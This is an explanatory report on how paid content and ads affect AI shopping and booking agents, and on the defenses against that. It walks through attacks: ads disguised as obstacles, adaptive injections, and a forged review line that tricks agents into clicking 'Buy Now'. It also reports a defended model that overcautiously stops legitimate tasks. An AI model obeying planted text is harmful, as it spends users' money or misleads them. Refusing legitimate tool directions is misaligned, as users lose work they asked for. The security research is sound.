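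DoubleVerify, which sells tools to filter out bot traffic, found that AI bots made up to 15% of the clicks on ads not protected by such tools. It wants to remove these clicks from advertisers' results, although it accepts that the bots aren't necessarily fraudulent. Its figure includes both agents and programs that collect data from web pages, so it doesn't show how many of the clicks came from agents working for someone.

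Suppose a hotel pays a travel site $4 a click and gets 100 clicks, 15 of them from AI bots. It spends $60 of its $400 on clicks that no person made. But if one of those 15 came from an agent that then booked a three-night stay, that click may have been worth more than all the others. Under a rule that treats every automated click as invalid, the hotel would get this booking without paying the travel site.

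An opinion article in AdExchanger argues for distinguishing wasteful or fraudulent bots from agents that act for real people. Publir's *When Ad Exchanges Start Calling Agentic Traffic 'Invalid'* warns that shopping and review sites could lose income under the present rules, and reports no sign that the bodies that set them have formally begun a revision. Advertisers could avoid much of this dispute by paying for bookings instead of clicks, but that would give the sites that show the ads a stronger reason to steer agents toward the sponsor.

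Agents may rarely click on ordinary ads by accident. In the AdInject experiment, neither model ever clicked on the coffee ad, but both often clicked on an ad disguised as an obstacle. A dishonest publisher could make money by arranging its pages so that agents mistake ads for buttons they need. This would be a cheaper version of Methbot, because other people's agents would supply the clicks and the publisher wouldn't have to rent servers or infect computers.

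Filtering out agents before an ad loads would protect advertisers' budgets and keep malicious ads away from the agents. But Adalytics found that filters can miss even bots that identify themselves. An agent that works inside its user's own browser is harder to spot because it has the same internet address and logins as the user.

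## Can a model be taught to recognise and discount paid content?

An agent can discount paid text only if someone labels it, the label reaches the model, and the model has learned how to use the label. Training has made models much better at ignoring commands in outside text, though attackers who adapt to a defence still get some commands past it. Researchers have done far less to teach models how much weight to give a paid claim.

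### What the law requires

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has an informal staff guide to help businesses follow its policy on deceptive ad formats. The guide covers native advertising, which means ads that resemble the articles, listings or videos around them. The policy treats an ad's format as deceptive if it materially misleads people about the ad's commercial nature, according to the Benton Institute's *FTC Issues Enforcement Policy Statement Addressing “Native” Advertising and Deceptively Formatted Advertisements*. The reasoning is that people who know where a claim comes from can decide how much weight to give it.

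Under the guide, labels should be large, have strong contrast and generally sit in front of or above the headline, according to the law firm Revision Legal. Dorsey & Whitney's *Going Native?* (2016) notes that the FTC suggests plain terms such as "Ad" or "Paid Advertisement" and encourages shading or borders. "Sponsored by" may be too weak because readers may learn from it who paid, but not that the advertiser also influenced the content, as Quarles & Brady's *The FTC Issues Guidance on Native Advertising* explains.

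In the European Union, Article 26 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to tell each user, as an ad appears, that it is an ad, on whose behalf it is shown, who paid for it if that is someone else, and the main reasons the user is seeing it. Small platforms are exempt. EU consumer law separately bans search results that hide payments for a higher ranking, so a booking site must disclose when a hotel has paid for the top place.

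The FTC's rules and the Digital Services Act both concern what a person can notice. According to Econsultancy, the FTC requires labels to be clear on all devices and platforms that consumers may use to view the ads, but it's uncertain whether an agent counts as a device or platform. The Digital Services Act also promotes voluntary technical standards for marking ads, which could include a label that software can read.

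### What survives when a page becomes text

Some agents work from screenshots, in which a shaded box stays visible. Many also use a program that turns the page into text. In several browser agents, this program strips out the HTML code, removes invisible content, and gives each remaining button, link or piece of text an identifier, usually a number (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026, *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*). The model receives the resulting list.

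The table shows what this would do to common ways of marking an ad.

| How the site marks the ad | In a screenshot | In the text list |
|---|---|---|
| The word "Ad" as ordinary text | Visible | Present, but perhaps as a separate item from the ad |
| Shading or a border | Visible | Lost |
| The word "Ad" inside an image | Visible | Lost, unless the image has a written description |
| A mark in the page's code | Invisible | Lost, unless the program keeps it |

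Even if a site follows the FTC's advice on position, contrast and shading, the agent might therefore receive only the word "Ad" somewhere above a hotel's name.

Blind people who use screen readers, which read pages aloud, have a similar problem. Yeung, Kohno and Roesner (2024), in *Analyzing the (In)Accessibility of Online Advertisements*, note that most advertisers design for people who can see, so their ads may not work well with screen readers. They collected ads from 90 websites over a month and interviewed 13 blind people about them. More accessible ads would probably help agents too, because agents and screen readers both depend on the text behind the design.

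Ads that meet accessibility standards can still mislead. Virginia Tech's *New research exposes harmful digital ad practices* (2025) describes a study of nearly 100,000 ads, in which researchers found misleading and potentially deceptive content in 27% of those that met the standards.

### Labels for software

Since 2019, Google has asked site owners to label paid links with the attribute rel="sponsored", so that its search engine doesn't count them as recommendations. An agent's page reader could keep this attribute and print "paid link" beside the link's text. But the attribute applies only to links, so it wouldn't identify a sponsored paragraph or a hotel that paid for a higher place in a list.

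A hotel search tool could attach fields to every listing showing whether the hotel made any payment, such as a fee for a higher position or a commission on bookings, and who wrote the description. These fields form a provenance tag, a machine-readable record of where content came from and whether it was paid for. Software could use the tag before the model reads the results, for example by shuffling them so that no hotel benefits from a position it bought.

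Tags are reliable only if whoever fills them in is honest. A dishonest service can leave them blank, and a hotel that pays for fake reviews won't label those reviews as paid. If agents penalized labeled content heavily, honest advertisers would lose bookings to competitors who hid their payments, which would discourage labeling.

A digital signature solves part of this problem. The sender's software uses a secret key to compute a signature from the text and its tag, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If someone edits the text or changes the tag from "paid" to "unpaid" on the way, the check fails. Email providers use a similar method to confirm which domain sent a message, and the C2PA standard attaches signed records of origin to images and video.

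A signature proves who sent the text, not that the text is safe. Scammers can sign their own content, just as spammers can send properly signed email from a domain they bought that morning. The signature is more useful afterward, when a platform wants to know who was responsible. Ordinary software also has to check the signature, because if a model relies on a line that says "signature valid", anyone can fake the result by typing that line.

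### Marking untrusted text

Developers can treat all outside content as untrusted and mark it themselves, without waiting for websites to label ads. This method is called spotlighting. *No More, No Less* (2026) describes a simple version. The developer's program draws a random 12-character code for each run and puts markers containing it around every tool result. A rule added to the user's instruction defines anything between the markers as data, never a command. Because the code changes every time, an attacker can't write a matching end marker in advance.

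Other versions alter the text itself. For example, the program can encode it so that "hotel" becomes "aG90ZWw=". The model can still decode this, but the text no longer looks like something the user typed.

In the original 2024 tests, spotlighting cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%, according to *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* (2026). In October 2026, *RAISED* (Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues) found little or no benefit on two recent open models. Attacks on Gemma 4 12B succeeded slightly more often with spotlighting (43.9%) than without it (39.5%), and the rate for Nemotron 3 Nano fell only from 11.7% to 11.4%.

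*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) proves that no reversible marking can guarantee safety by itself. For every model that obeys a command in plain text, there is a possible model that would obey the same command in marked text. Spotlighting is therefore secure only if the actual model ignores commands in marked text. Developers can test whether it does, but they can't prove it. The explicit warnings that failed in AdInject had the same weakness.

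One proposed improvement uses boundaries that an attacker can't type. In *LTBD* (2026), the boundaries are lists of numbers that the model learns during training and that don't correspond to any ordinary text. When attackers added forged boundaries, the highest attack success rate on three small models was 0.48%. This is encouraging, but the models were trained on the same kinds of forgery used in the test, and an ad can mislead without forging a boundary.

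### Training models to rank instructions

In 2024, OpenAI researchers proposed training models to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of a model's instructions. If two instructions conflict, the model should follow the one from the higher-ranked source. *IH-Challenge* (Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues, 2026) uses the current order, which puts OpenAI's own rules first, then the developer's instructions, then the user's, and tool results last.

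They trained GPT-5-Mini on this ranking as follows:

1. Each exercise starts with a high-priority instruction that a short program can check, such as keeping a PIN secret.
2. A second model writes a lower-priority message intended to make GPT-5-Mini break that instruction. It tries the message on the current version of GPT-5-Mini and revises it.
3. GPT-5-Mini answers several times. The program grades the answers, and training makes the successful kind more likely.

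Some exercises contain requests that only look forbidden, such as one for a password that the instructions say isn't confidential. Without these exercises, the model could score well by refusing everything. When the researchers left them out, the model refused harmless requests more often.

Training raised the share of attacks the model resisted from 44% to 100% in OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection, but only from 88% to 91% in a public test, CyberSecEval 2. The researchers also paid 127 people to attack the models and refine their attempts. The attackers succeeded in 36.2% of assignments against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per assignment against the latter. Adding a second model to check the answers reduced the rate to 7.1%. The assignments were exercises like the PIN one and didn't involve web pages.

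The ranking is less helpful with advertising. Under Guo and colleagues' formal rule, a model should follow a lower-priority instruction when it is compatible with the higher-priority ones. Suppose a user wants a Lisbon hotel for under €150 a night, and a €130 listing says to add breakfast for €10. The user hasn't ruled out breakfast, so the rule, read literally, would let the advertiser decide anything the user left unspecified, although the researchers also describe tool results as untrusted. The ranking also concerns only instructions, so it doesn't determine how far the model should believe a claim that the rooms are quiet.

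Whether a model follows an instruction also seems to depend on where the instruction appears. In *Where You Inject Matters* (2026), an agent running on GPT-5.4 followed the same harmful instructions 2.6 times as often when they were in a software project's documentation as when they were in code or data files. Programmers expect to find guidance in documentation. On a booking site, an agent may similarly be more likely to follow harmful instructions in a hotel's check-in information than in its banner ad.

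### The cost of distrust

A model can learn to distrust outside text too much. Dhouib and colleagues describe a case in which a user asked an agent to change a password without further help, and the site sent a verification code. The original model used its tools to find the code and finished the job, but a model trained against prompt injection stopped and asked the user for the code. Training had often punished the model for following directions in tool results and seldom rewarded it for following legitimate ones. A booking agent with this habit might stop at any checkout page that required it to confirm an email address.

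Their method, RAISED, tries to prevent this by using the original model as the teacher. The original model completes a task with clean tool results, and the researchers record how likely it thought each possible next word was. They then plant an injection in the tool results and train a copy to make the same predictions anyway. For each word, the training penalty is:

penalty = Σ q(w) × ln[q(w) ÷ p(w)]

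Here q(w) is the probability the original model gave to word w after reading the clean text, and p(w) is the copy's probability after reading the text with the injection. Suppose the original model gives "book" 90% and "wait" 10%, and the copy gives them 60% and 40% because of the injection. The penalty is 0.9 × ln(1.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.25), or about 0.23. It falls to zero when the copy predicts as if the injection weren't there. The copy also trains on clean text, including tasks that it can finish only by following legitimate directions in a tool result, so training doesn't reward ignoring tool results altogether.

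### Separate detectors

A detector is a second program, usually a small language model, that checks outside text before the agent reads it. Developers can add one without retraining anything. According to *ResumeShield* (2026), the main weaknesses are that an attacker can reword a command until the detector no longer recognizes it, and that a large language model used as a detector may obey commands in the text it is supposed to inspect.

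False alarms add up when an agent reads many listings. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of harmless listings and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm among 50 harmless listings is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. The agent then has to drop an honest hotel or interrupt the user.

Detectors also look for commands, and most ads don't contain any. One detector, DataSentinel, tells a model to repeat a secret phrase and ignore the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the phrase, the text has probably hijacked the model. *Prompt Injection Through Forensic Evidence* points out that false claims don't interfere with this test, so it would miss a false claim about a hotel. No detector can tell from the words alone whether a hotel paid for its position, because the same description could appear in a free listing.

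Dhouib and colleagues compared all these approaches on *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a set of simulated tasks in email, banking, travel and workplace chat. The table gives their results for Gemma 4 12B. Prompt Guard 2 is a detector. SecAlign++ is an older method that trains the model to prefer answers that do the user's task over answers that follow an injection.

| Defense | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without attacks | Tasks completed under attack |
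|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.5% | 84.5% | 64.0% |
| Spotlighting | 43.9% | 80.4% | 55.8% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 16.1% | 84.5% | 42.9% |
| SecAlign++ | 1.1% | 77.3% | 74.8% |
| RAISED | 1.0% | 83.5% | 80.5% |

Prompt Guard 2 stopped more than half of the attacks that would have succeeded, but the agent finished fewer of its users' tasks than it did with no defense. That drop might be enough for an advertiser who only wanted to disrupt a competitor's bookings. The two training methods did much better. However, all of these attacks were fixed in advance by attackers who didn't know which defense they faced.

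### When the attacker adapts

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defenses against attackers who could keep improving their texts. The attack programs repeatedly proposed texts, scored how close each came to working, and based the next ones on the best. In one method, a language model rewrote the most promising attacks.

Spotlighting had let through as little as 1% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the adaptive attack succeeded against it more than 95% of the time. Against Meta SecAlign, from the paper that introduced SecAlign++, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%. More than 90% of attacks got past three detectors, including Prompt Guard, and 71% got past a fourth, PIGuard. Participants in a competition with over 500 entrants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting. On a selected set of cases, the search program succeeded in 69%,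 while the participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

One successful attack used a false claim that company policy required the agent to delete a file whenever it moved a meeting. The claim contained no command to ignore the user, and a detector would have trouble flagging it without also flagging real company policies.

These attackers had advantages that an advertiser would normally lack. They could try many texts, and when attacking the detectors they could see each detector's confidence score. An advertiser can practice on a public model but usually can't see the private filters around someone else's agent. The defended models are also old by now. The study is better evidence that fixed tests make defenses look too strong than that 95% of attacks would work today. The published tests of RAISED didn't include this kind of attack, so RAISED may also be weaker than its 1.0% result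 suggests.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) tested models with no added defenses, which shows how much protection training alone provides. The attack program used GPT-5 to write and improve injections for 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. One version wrote text meant to work across many tasks, which is closer to the position of an advertiser, who rarely knows exactly what the user asked.

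That version succeeded in 45.2% of trials against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and in 4.7% against GPT-5. The 4.7% rate understates the risk from repeated attempts. The researchers wrote four attacks for GPT-5 and ran each one six times, and at least one attempt succeeded in 30% of the combinations.

Some of the results favor the defender:

- The researchers kept travel tasks out of the examples used to develop the general attack. It then never worked on GPT-5's travel tasks, so an attacker may have to practice on the right kind of errand.
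- Meaningless strings of characters that hijacked Qwen3-4B worked less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In TRAP, attacks that worked on a strong model often worked on weaker ones, but the reverse seems much harder.
- GPT-5 often asked the user a question instead of acting, which stopped the attack. An agent working unsupervised would have nobody to ask.

The quality of the attacker's model also mattered. When GPT-5-mini wrote the general attack instead of GPT-5, the attack succeeded against GPT-5 only 0.4% of the time. Attackers can therefore expect better results as the models available to them improve, and defenders will have to improve to keep the same level of safety.

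Claims of authority and orders to drop the current task mostly failed against GPT-5. The attacks that worked looked like ordinary content, such as payment details on a bill the user had asked the agent to read. Advertising is similarly hard to defend against, because a hotel page normally includes prices, conditions and booking instructions.

### When data imitates trusted data

In July 2026, Choi and colleagues described agent data injection, an attack that gives the model no new instruction. A tool result mixes facts from the service, such as who sent an email, with text from strangers, such as the email's contents. Punctuation and field names separate the two. An attacker can write text that imitates this structure, so that the model treats part of a stranger's message as a fact from the service.

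SQL injection needs the exact punctuation that the database recognizes, but a rough imitation can work on a model because the model infers what the punctuation means. In tests on GPT-5.2, the attack succeeded 41.8% of the time when the tool had altered the attacker's quotation marks to try to make them harmless, and 38.8% of the time when the attacker used dollar signs instead.

An attacker could use a product review to make an agent buy something on a shopping page. The agent sees the page as a numbered list, and the review imitates a line in that list. The fake line describes a harmless "Read More" button but gives it the number of the real "Buy Now" button, so an agent summarizing reviews tries to read more and buys the product. This worked on three real browser agents: Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser. Claude in Chrome asked the user before clicking, but its message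 didn't identify the button. The attack failed on OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, which gives page elements random codes that the attacker can't predict.

Choi and colleagues then tested ordinary injections and data injections on an AgentDojo agent using GPT-5.2. With no added defense, 0.2% of the ordinary injections and 49.1% of the data injections succeeded. Prompt Guard 2 caught about a third of the ordinary injections and none of the 108 data injections. A second model that checked whether the agent's actions matched the user's request reduced the success rate of data injections only to 45.4%, because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, but with false data.

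This is a serious problem for provenance tags. A hotel writes its own description, which may sit in the same tool result as the site's rating and "sponsored" field. The hotel could end its description with an imitation of another listing that has a better rating and no sponsorship. Choi and colleagues didn't test sponsored listings, but their attacks forged similar facts, including who wrote a comment.

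Random codes help here too. In simple tests of structured data, adding a secret six-character code to every field name cut the attackers' success rate from 31–43%, depending on the model, to at most 3%. A code of lowercase letters and digits would have about 2.2 billion possible values. In the full agent tests, 28.7% of attacks still succeeded. Most of these added a fake item to a list that the agent processed as a whole, such as an extra payment in a total. A fake hotel in a comparison might get through in the same way.

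Removing suspicious punctuation from strangers' text also blocked most attacks, but it damaged ordinary web addresses and file names, so the models answered fewer legitimate questions correctly. The only design that stopped every data injection tracks where data came from and limits how the agent can use it, but it left many tasks unfinished.

### What should an agent do with a perfect label?

Suppose every paid sentence arrived with a label that nobody could forge or remove. The agent would still need a policy for it.

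An agent could ignore paid content completely. This is the safest choice against hidden commands, and it removes any advantage gained by paying. But the agent would lose the information in honest ads, and on a booking site where every hotel pays a commission, it might have nothing left to compare.

Discounting keeps the useful information. Psychologists call the relevant skill vigilance, and *Under the Influence* (2026), which studies it in AI agents, describes it as monitoring other people's reliability and motives. *Beyond Skepticism* (2026) connects a speaker's incentives to how far a listener should change their mind. Probability can make this precise. Suppose 30% of the hotels in a Lisbon neighborhood are quiet, and a listing calls its hotel quiet. The right response depends on how often such a source would say so if it weren't true:

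| Who says the hotel is quiet | Says so when it's true | Says so when it's false | Chance the hotel is quiet |
|---|---|---|---|
| An independent guest | 80% | 20% | 63% |
| The hotel's ad | 95% | 80% | 34% |

The figures are invented, but they show why applying the same penalty to every sponsored listing is a poor rule. The agent should barely change its estimate in response to the ad's claim about noise, but it should fully believe a price that the booking site guarantees, whoever paid to display it. The models in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop seemed to penalise all sponsored listings equally.

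Discounting is also hard to verify. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes that an agent's decision should depend only on content relevant to the task and shouldn't change when someone adds irrelevant manipulation. A developer could test this with two descriptions of a hotel that give the same facts, one more enthusiastically than the other. But it is hard to decide what counts as relevant. "Steps from the beach", for example, is both a sales phrase and something a traveler wants to know.

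Finally, the agent could pass the label on and let the user judge. This respects people who don't mind advertising, and the law already takes this approach. The agent has to keep the label attached through every summary and comparison, so that "according to the hotel's ad, the rooms are quiet" doesn't turn into "the rooms are quiet". Even then, the label may have as little effect as the labels in Salvi and colleagues' book experiment. The label also comes too late if the agent has already rejected nine of the ten hotels.

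The policies suit different parts of the job. For the Lisbon booking, the agent's software could shuffle the listings so that paying for a position has no effect, and the model could use the prices and locations while giving little weight to the adjectives. If it still ranked a hotel that had paid first, it could disclose the payment and name the best hotel that hadn't paid. A user could reasonably want a stricter policy, and a company that earns money from the ads has a reason to set a looser default.

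## Can an agent be built so that paid content cannot command it?

Developers can build an agent so that an ad can't add an action to the user's task, even if the ad completely fools the model that reads it. They have separate parts of the system read content and take actions, so safety doesn't depend on a model recognizing an attack. Agents built this way complete fewer tasks. They are much better protected against added actions than against a false or flattering claim that changes which hotel they book.

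### Planning without reading

Privilege separation is a design in which the part of a system that reads untrusted content cannot itself take consequential actions. Simon Willison proposed a version for language models in 2023. As Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, explain, it uses two models and some ordinary code:

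1. The planner, a model that can call tools, receives the user's request and nothing that strangers wrote. It decides what to do.
2. When a tool returns outside text, the code stores the text under a name and gives the planner only the name.
3. If the task requires someone to interpret the text, the code passes it to the reader, a second model with no tools. The code stores the reader's answer under another name.
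4. The planner can request an action that uses a stored answer, such as a booking at HOTEL_1. The code fills in the real value as it makes the call, so the planner never sees it.

A planted instruction can still hijack the reader, but the reader can only produce text. *Twin Agent* (2026) expresses the same rule in symbols by setting the planner's untrusted input to the empty set.

In CaMeL (2025), by Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, the planner writes a short program from the user's request. Ordinary software then runs it and calls the reader where needed. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues place this among several related designs. The last column of the table applies each design to a hotel booking.

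| Design | How it works | What a hotel's text could still change |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, but the agent can't compare hotels |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any results | The details of those actions, such as which hotel to book |
| Map-reduce | A separate reader handles each listing and returns a short, restricted answer | That hotel's own assessment |
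| Planner and reader, including CaMeL | The planner handles stored values by name only | The stored values |

For example, a user might ask an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. The plan has two steps, reading the calendar and sending one email, and the address comes from the user. An instruction hidden in a calendar entry can't add a recipient or a third step, but it can rewrite the body of the email.

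These designs assume that the user's request is safe. If the user pastes in an offer from an ad, the ad's text reaches the planner directly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest deleting the user's message once the system has turned it into a database query, so that pasted text can't influence how the agent presents the results, though it could still influence the query.

### Rules that ordinary code can check

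Even with separation, a system needs a way to determine which stored values are safe to use in which actions. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that attaches two labels to every piece of data. One records whether the data came from a trusted source, and the other lists who may read it.

When the agent combines two pieces of data, the result gets the stricter labels. If either piece is untrusted, so is the result. If each has a list of permitted readers, only people on both lists may read the combination. Suppose the user and a hotel chain may read a loyalty number, and the user and their partner may read an itinerary. Then for a message containing both:

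{user, hotel chain} ∩ {user, partner} = {user}

The agent may not send that message to the hotel chain.

Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels against a policy. One policy allows a consequential action only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows private data to go only to people who have permission to read it. Developers can also apply strict and loose rules to different parts of a single action. For example, they can require that a message's recipient come from a trusted source but allow the message's text to draw on a web search.

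An ordinary agent does badly under such rules because everything it reads goes into one context. Once it reads a single hotel review, the whole context counts as untrusted, and the policy blocks the booking. FIDES avoids this by storing untrusted text outside the planner's context while still giving the planner the trusted fields.

Sometimes the planner has to know what the text contains before it can choose the next step. FIDES can then restrict the reader to answering yes or no, or choosing from a short list. An attacker can still make the reader give the wrong answer, but can't use that answer to pass an instruction to the planner.

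Costa and colleagues acknowledge that although the guarantee blocks direct leaks of private data, someone who can watch the agent's actions may still learn about that data. For example, if an agent asks a hotel about a date only when the user's calendar is free, the hotel learns that the user is free that day.

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* proposes a different standard, which compares an agent with a hypothetical version that has the same plan and checks but whose model never follows instructions in untrusted content. By this standard, an agent that accepts a hotel's false claim could still count as secure if the hypothetical version would have accepted it too.

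### The Lisbon booking under these rules

For the Lisbon request, the planner might write a program with four steps:

1. Search a booking site for hotels in Lisbon on the user's dates for under €150 a night.
2. Have the reader score each hotel's description from 0 to 10 against what the user wants.
3. Choose the hotel with the highest score.
4. Check the price and book a standard room with the user's card.

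An ad that orders the agent to forward the user's email fails because no step sends email. It fails however persuasive it is, and even if the reader obeys it.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a booking assistant that faces three other kinds of instruction planted in hotel descriptions. One is to book an expensive suite. This also fails, because the user chose the room type and the code checks the price. Another is to copy the user's personal data into the booking's comments field. The program leaves that field empty, and a policy on private data would block the call anyway.

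The third, which asks the agent always to book that hotel, can succeed. The hotel can also get the booking without giving an instruction. Suppose a €120 hotel scores 8 and a €140 hotel scores 7. If the second hotel's description falsely claims the best guest rating in the city, the reader may raise its score to 9, and the program then books it. Every check passes because the city, dates, room type and price are all correct.

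Restricting the reader's answers doesn't help here. A choice among ten hotels carries only about 3.3 bits of information (log₂ 10), which is far too little to contain a command but enough to decide which hotel gets the booking.

These designs therefore protect which actions an agent takes. They protect the data used in those actions only as far as a policy can check it. Developers can improve the checking in several ways:

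- The program can take the price and guest rating from the booking site's own fields, so that a hotel can't change them by writing something else in its description.
- A separate reader can handle each description. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend this for product reviews because a planted review then can't discredit a competing product.
- The program can limit how much the description counts. If it contributes at most 1 point to a 10-point total, no wording can overcome a lead of more than 1 point on price, location and rating.
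- The program can ignore the order of the listings, although payment may still decide which hotels it receives.

The limit on descriptions can make the agent miss useful details, such as a quiet courtyard that only the hotel's own text mentions. The site's rating may also be wrong if hotels pay for reviews.

### Test results and the tasks left undone

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's simulated tasks. Attacks succeeded 152 times against an ordinary agent running on GPT-4o, 21 times against FIDES with its policy checks off, and never with them on. The attacks were fixed in advance, but this matters less than usual because the checks would block a forbidden action whatever the attacker wrote.

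The figure of zero successful attacks depends on how success is defined. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on, and 14 in the travel tasks against a stricter version that never lets a model read untrusted text. Costa and colleagues inspected these cases and discounted all of them. Some involved actions that the system had blocked or that the policy allowed. Others only changed text without affecting the agent's actions, though that may be enough for an advertiser who wants a recommendation.

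The researchers also labeled every field that AgentDojo attacks target as untrusted. A developer of a real agent doesn't know in advance where attackers will write, and labeling everything as untrusted would block more legitimate work.

The agents finished fewer tasks with the checks in place. The table shows the share of tasks that each agent finished when nobody attacked it. The averages give the four kinds of task equal weight.

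| Agent, running on GPT-4o | Office | Travel | Banking | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% | 84.3% |
| Ordinary agent, with checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% | 41.9% |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% | 50.0% |

Costa and colleagues emphasize that FIDES finishes 8% more tasks than a basic agent under the same checks. Its completion rate is 34 percentage points lower than that of a basic agent with no protection.

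Travel is the exception, where the ordinary agent did better than FIDES even with the checks on. The policy let many travel tools act on untrusted information as long as no private data leaked, so it rarely blocked the ordinary agent. FIDES had to pass text to the reader in most of these tasks, and GPT-4o often mishandled the stored values.

With a better model, the agent fails fewer tasks. FIDES finished 68% of the travel tasks with o1, a reasoning model from 2024, instead of 41%. Current models would probably do better. But the policy is supposed to block some of the tasks it fails, such as reading a bill and following the payment instructions in it. A better model can't complete those unless the developer loosens the policy or the user approves the payment.

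CaMeL seems to have reduced task completion less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the approach to several agents working together, reports that on AgentDojo CaMeL was substantially more secure than spotlighting and two other simple defenses, with a comparatively modest drop in completed tasks.

### Longer tasks and real websites

A fixed plan suits a task whose steps the planner can foresee. *Twin Agent* points out that it suits software engineering less well, because the agent must keep checking results and changing its approach. Booking on an unfamiliar website is hard to plan for the same reason, because the planner can't know in advance where the buttons are, whether the hotel is full or whether the site will send a verification code.

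Developers can pass a summary of the untrusted text to the part of the agent that acts. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that, in a test on the OpenClaw personal agent, using separate agents for reading and acting improved security 323-fold. Requiring the reading agent to fill in a fixed format stopped the remaining successful attacks.

However, 63.7% of the injections still leaked into the reading agent's summaries. They did no harm in that test because the acting agent didn't carry them out. This is less reassuring for a hotel comparison, where the acting agent chooses based on the summary, so a sales claim in it can influence the choice without giving any instruction.

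*The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, notes that researchers have mostly studied privilege separation in simplified environments and that nobody has fully specified what security should mean for an agent on the web. A rule against sending money to strangers, for example, would also stop an agent from paying many hotels.

### Limiting which sites can affect a task

Some simpler limits give up part of the guarantee so that the agent can handle ordinary websites. In December 2025, Google described how its Chrome browser restricts its agent to sites relevant to the task. Chrome tracks which sites the agent may read and which it may also click and type on. The model doesn't receive any part of a page that comes from a site not on the list. A second model, which receives a description of each proposed action but not the web page, can veto actions that don't serve the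 user's goal.

The site restriction should work well against banner ads from an advertising network, which usually load from a different site. It should also stop a click from taking the agent to an advertiser's page unrelated to the task. But a booking site serves its sponsored listings itself, along with everything else the agent needs to read, so the restriction can't separate them from unpaid listings.

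### Meta's Rule of Two

In October 2025, Meta turned an idea similar to Willison's "lethal trifecta" into a design rule. Under its "Agents Rule of Two", an agent working without supervision should have at most two of these three properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to private data or sensitive systems.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

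Meta's third property is broader than Willison's because it covers actions such as purchases as well as leaks. The Lisbon agent has all three properties, so under the rule a person should supervise it.

A developer could instead split the job between two sessions. The first would read hotel pages with no access to the mailbox or the card. The second would start fresh, receive only the chosen hotel's name, dates and price, and make the booking. Commands in the hotel pages would never reach the session that has the card, but the hotel's name would, so any bias in the first session's choice would still affect the booking. The second session also has to read a checkout page, so the developer must either trust the booking site or have a person watch that step.

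### Asking the user first

Many agents ask the user for approval before they make a payment or send a message. This can stop an attack that no rule covers, provided the user reads the request and the request accurately describes what will happen.

People often don't read such requests. In *Android Permissions* (2012), Felt, Ha and colleagues found that only 17% of participants paid attention to an app's permissions while installing it. That study was about phones, and a request to spend €420 probably gets more attention than a list of technical permissions. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people may approve unsafe actions, and Costa and colleagues add that attackers can use social engineering on the person who approves.

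Even a careful user can miss an attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues give the example of private data hidden in an email as invisible characters. Reviewing an action is even harder for someone using a voice assistant. The request also has to identify the action, which Claude in Chrome's message did not do in the "Buy Now" attack.

A developer can make approvals more useful by having the agent ask rarely and show the facts that matter. For the Lisbon booking, these are the hotel, the total price with fees, the cancellation terms and who receives the money. The user would then see that the hotel advertised at €140 actually costs €165. They wouldn't see that the agent had passed over a better hotel at €120 unless the message also listed the runner-up.

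### Payments with a signed limit

Approval is more reliable if the agent can't alter what the user approved. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), announced in September 2025, does this with mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user authorized. When the user is present, they sign a mandate for a specific purchase at a specific price. For purchases made while they are away, they can sign one in advance that sets conditions, such as a maximum price.

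Suppose the user approves €420 for three nights at a named hotel. If planted text then causes the agent to pay a different company or add a €60 transfer, the payment no longer matches the mandate, and the payment system can refuse it. The check doesn't use a language model, so the planted text can't influence it as it did the agent.

A mandate signed in advance gives less protection. If it allows "any hotel in Lisbon for under €150 a night", the agent can book either the best hotel or the sponsored one. A mandate also doesn't protect a user who signs it because they believed a false description. Because mandates cover only payments, even a perfect one wouldn't stop an agent from leaking the user's email.

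### Removing ads before the agent sees them

An agent's software could also delete ads before the model reads the page, as ad blockers do for people. Blockers typically use lists of known advertising servers and of page elements that usually hold ads. An agent could use the same lists without relying on a model's judgment.

This would stop the kind of attack in AdInject. It would also remove honest banners that might influence the agent's choice. An attacker could try to avoid the lists, but would then lose much of an advertising network's reach.

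A blocker would miss much paid content because it can't easily recognize a sponsored article, a paid review, a commission-based ranking or an advertisement inside a tool result. It can find a sponsored hotel listing if the site labels it clearly, but deleting the listing may hurt the user, because a hotel that paid for its position may also be the best one. It would be better to remove only the advantage the hotel paid for. The software could delete the sponsored copy when the same hotel also appears unpaid, and otherwise shuffle the listing among the rest.

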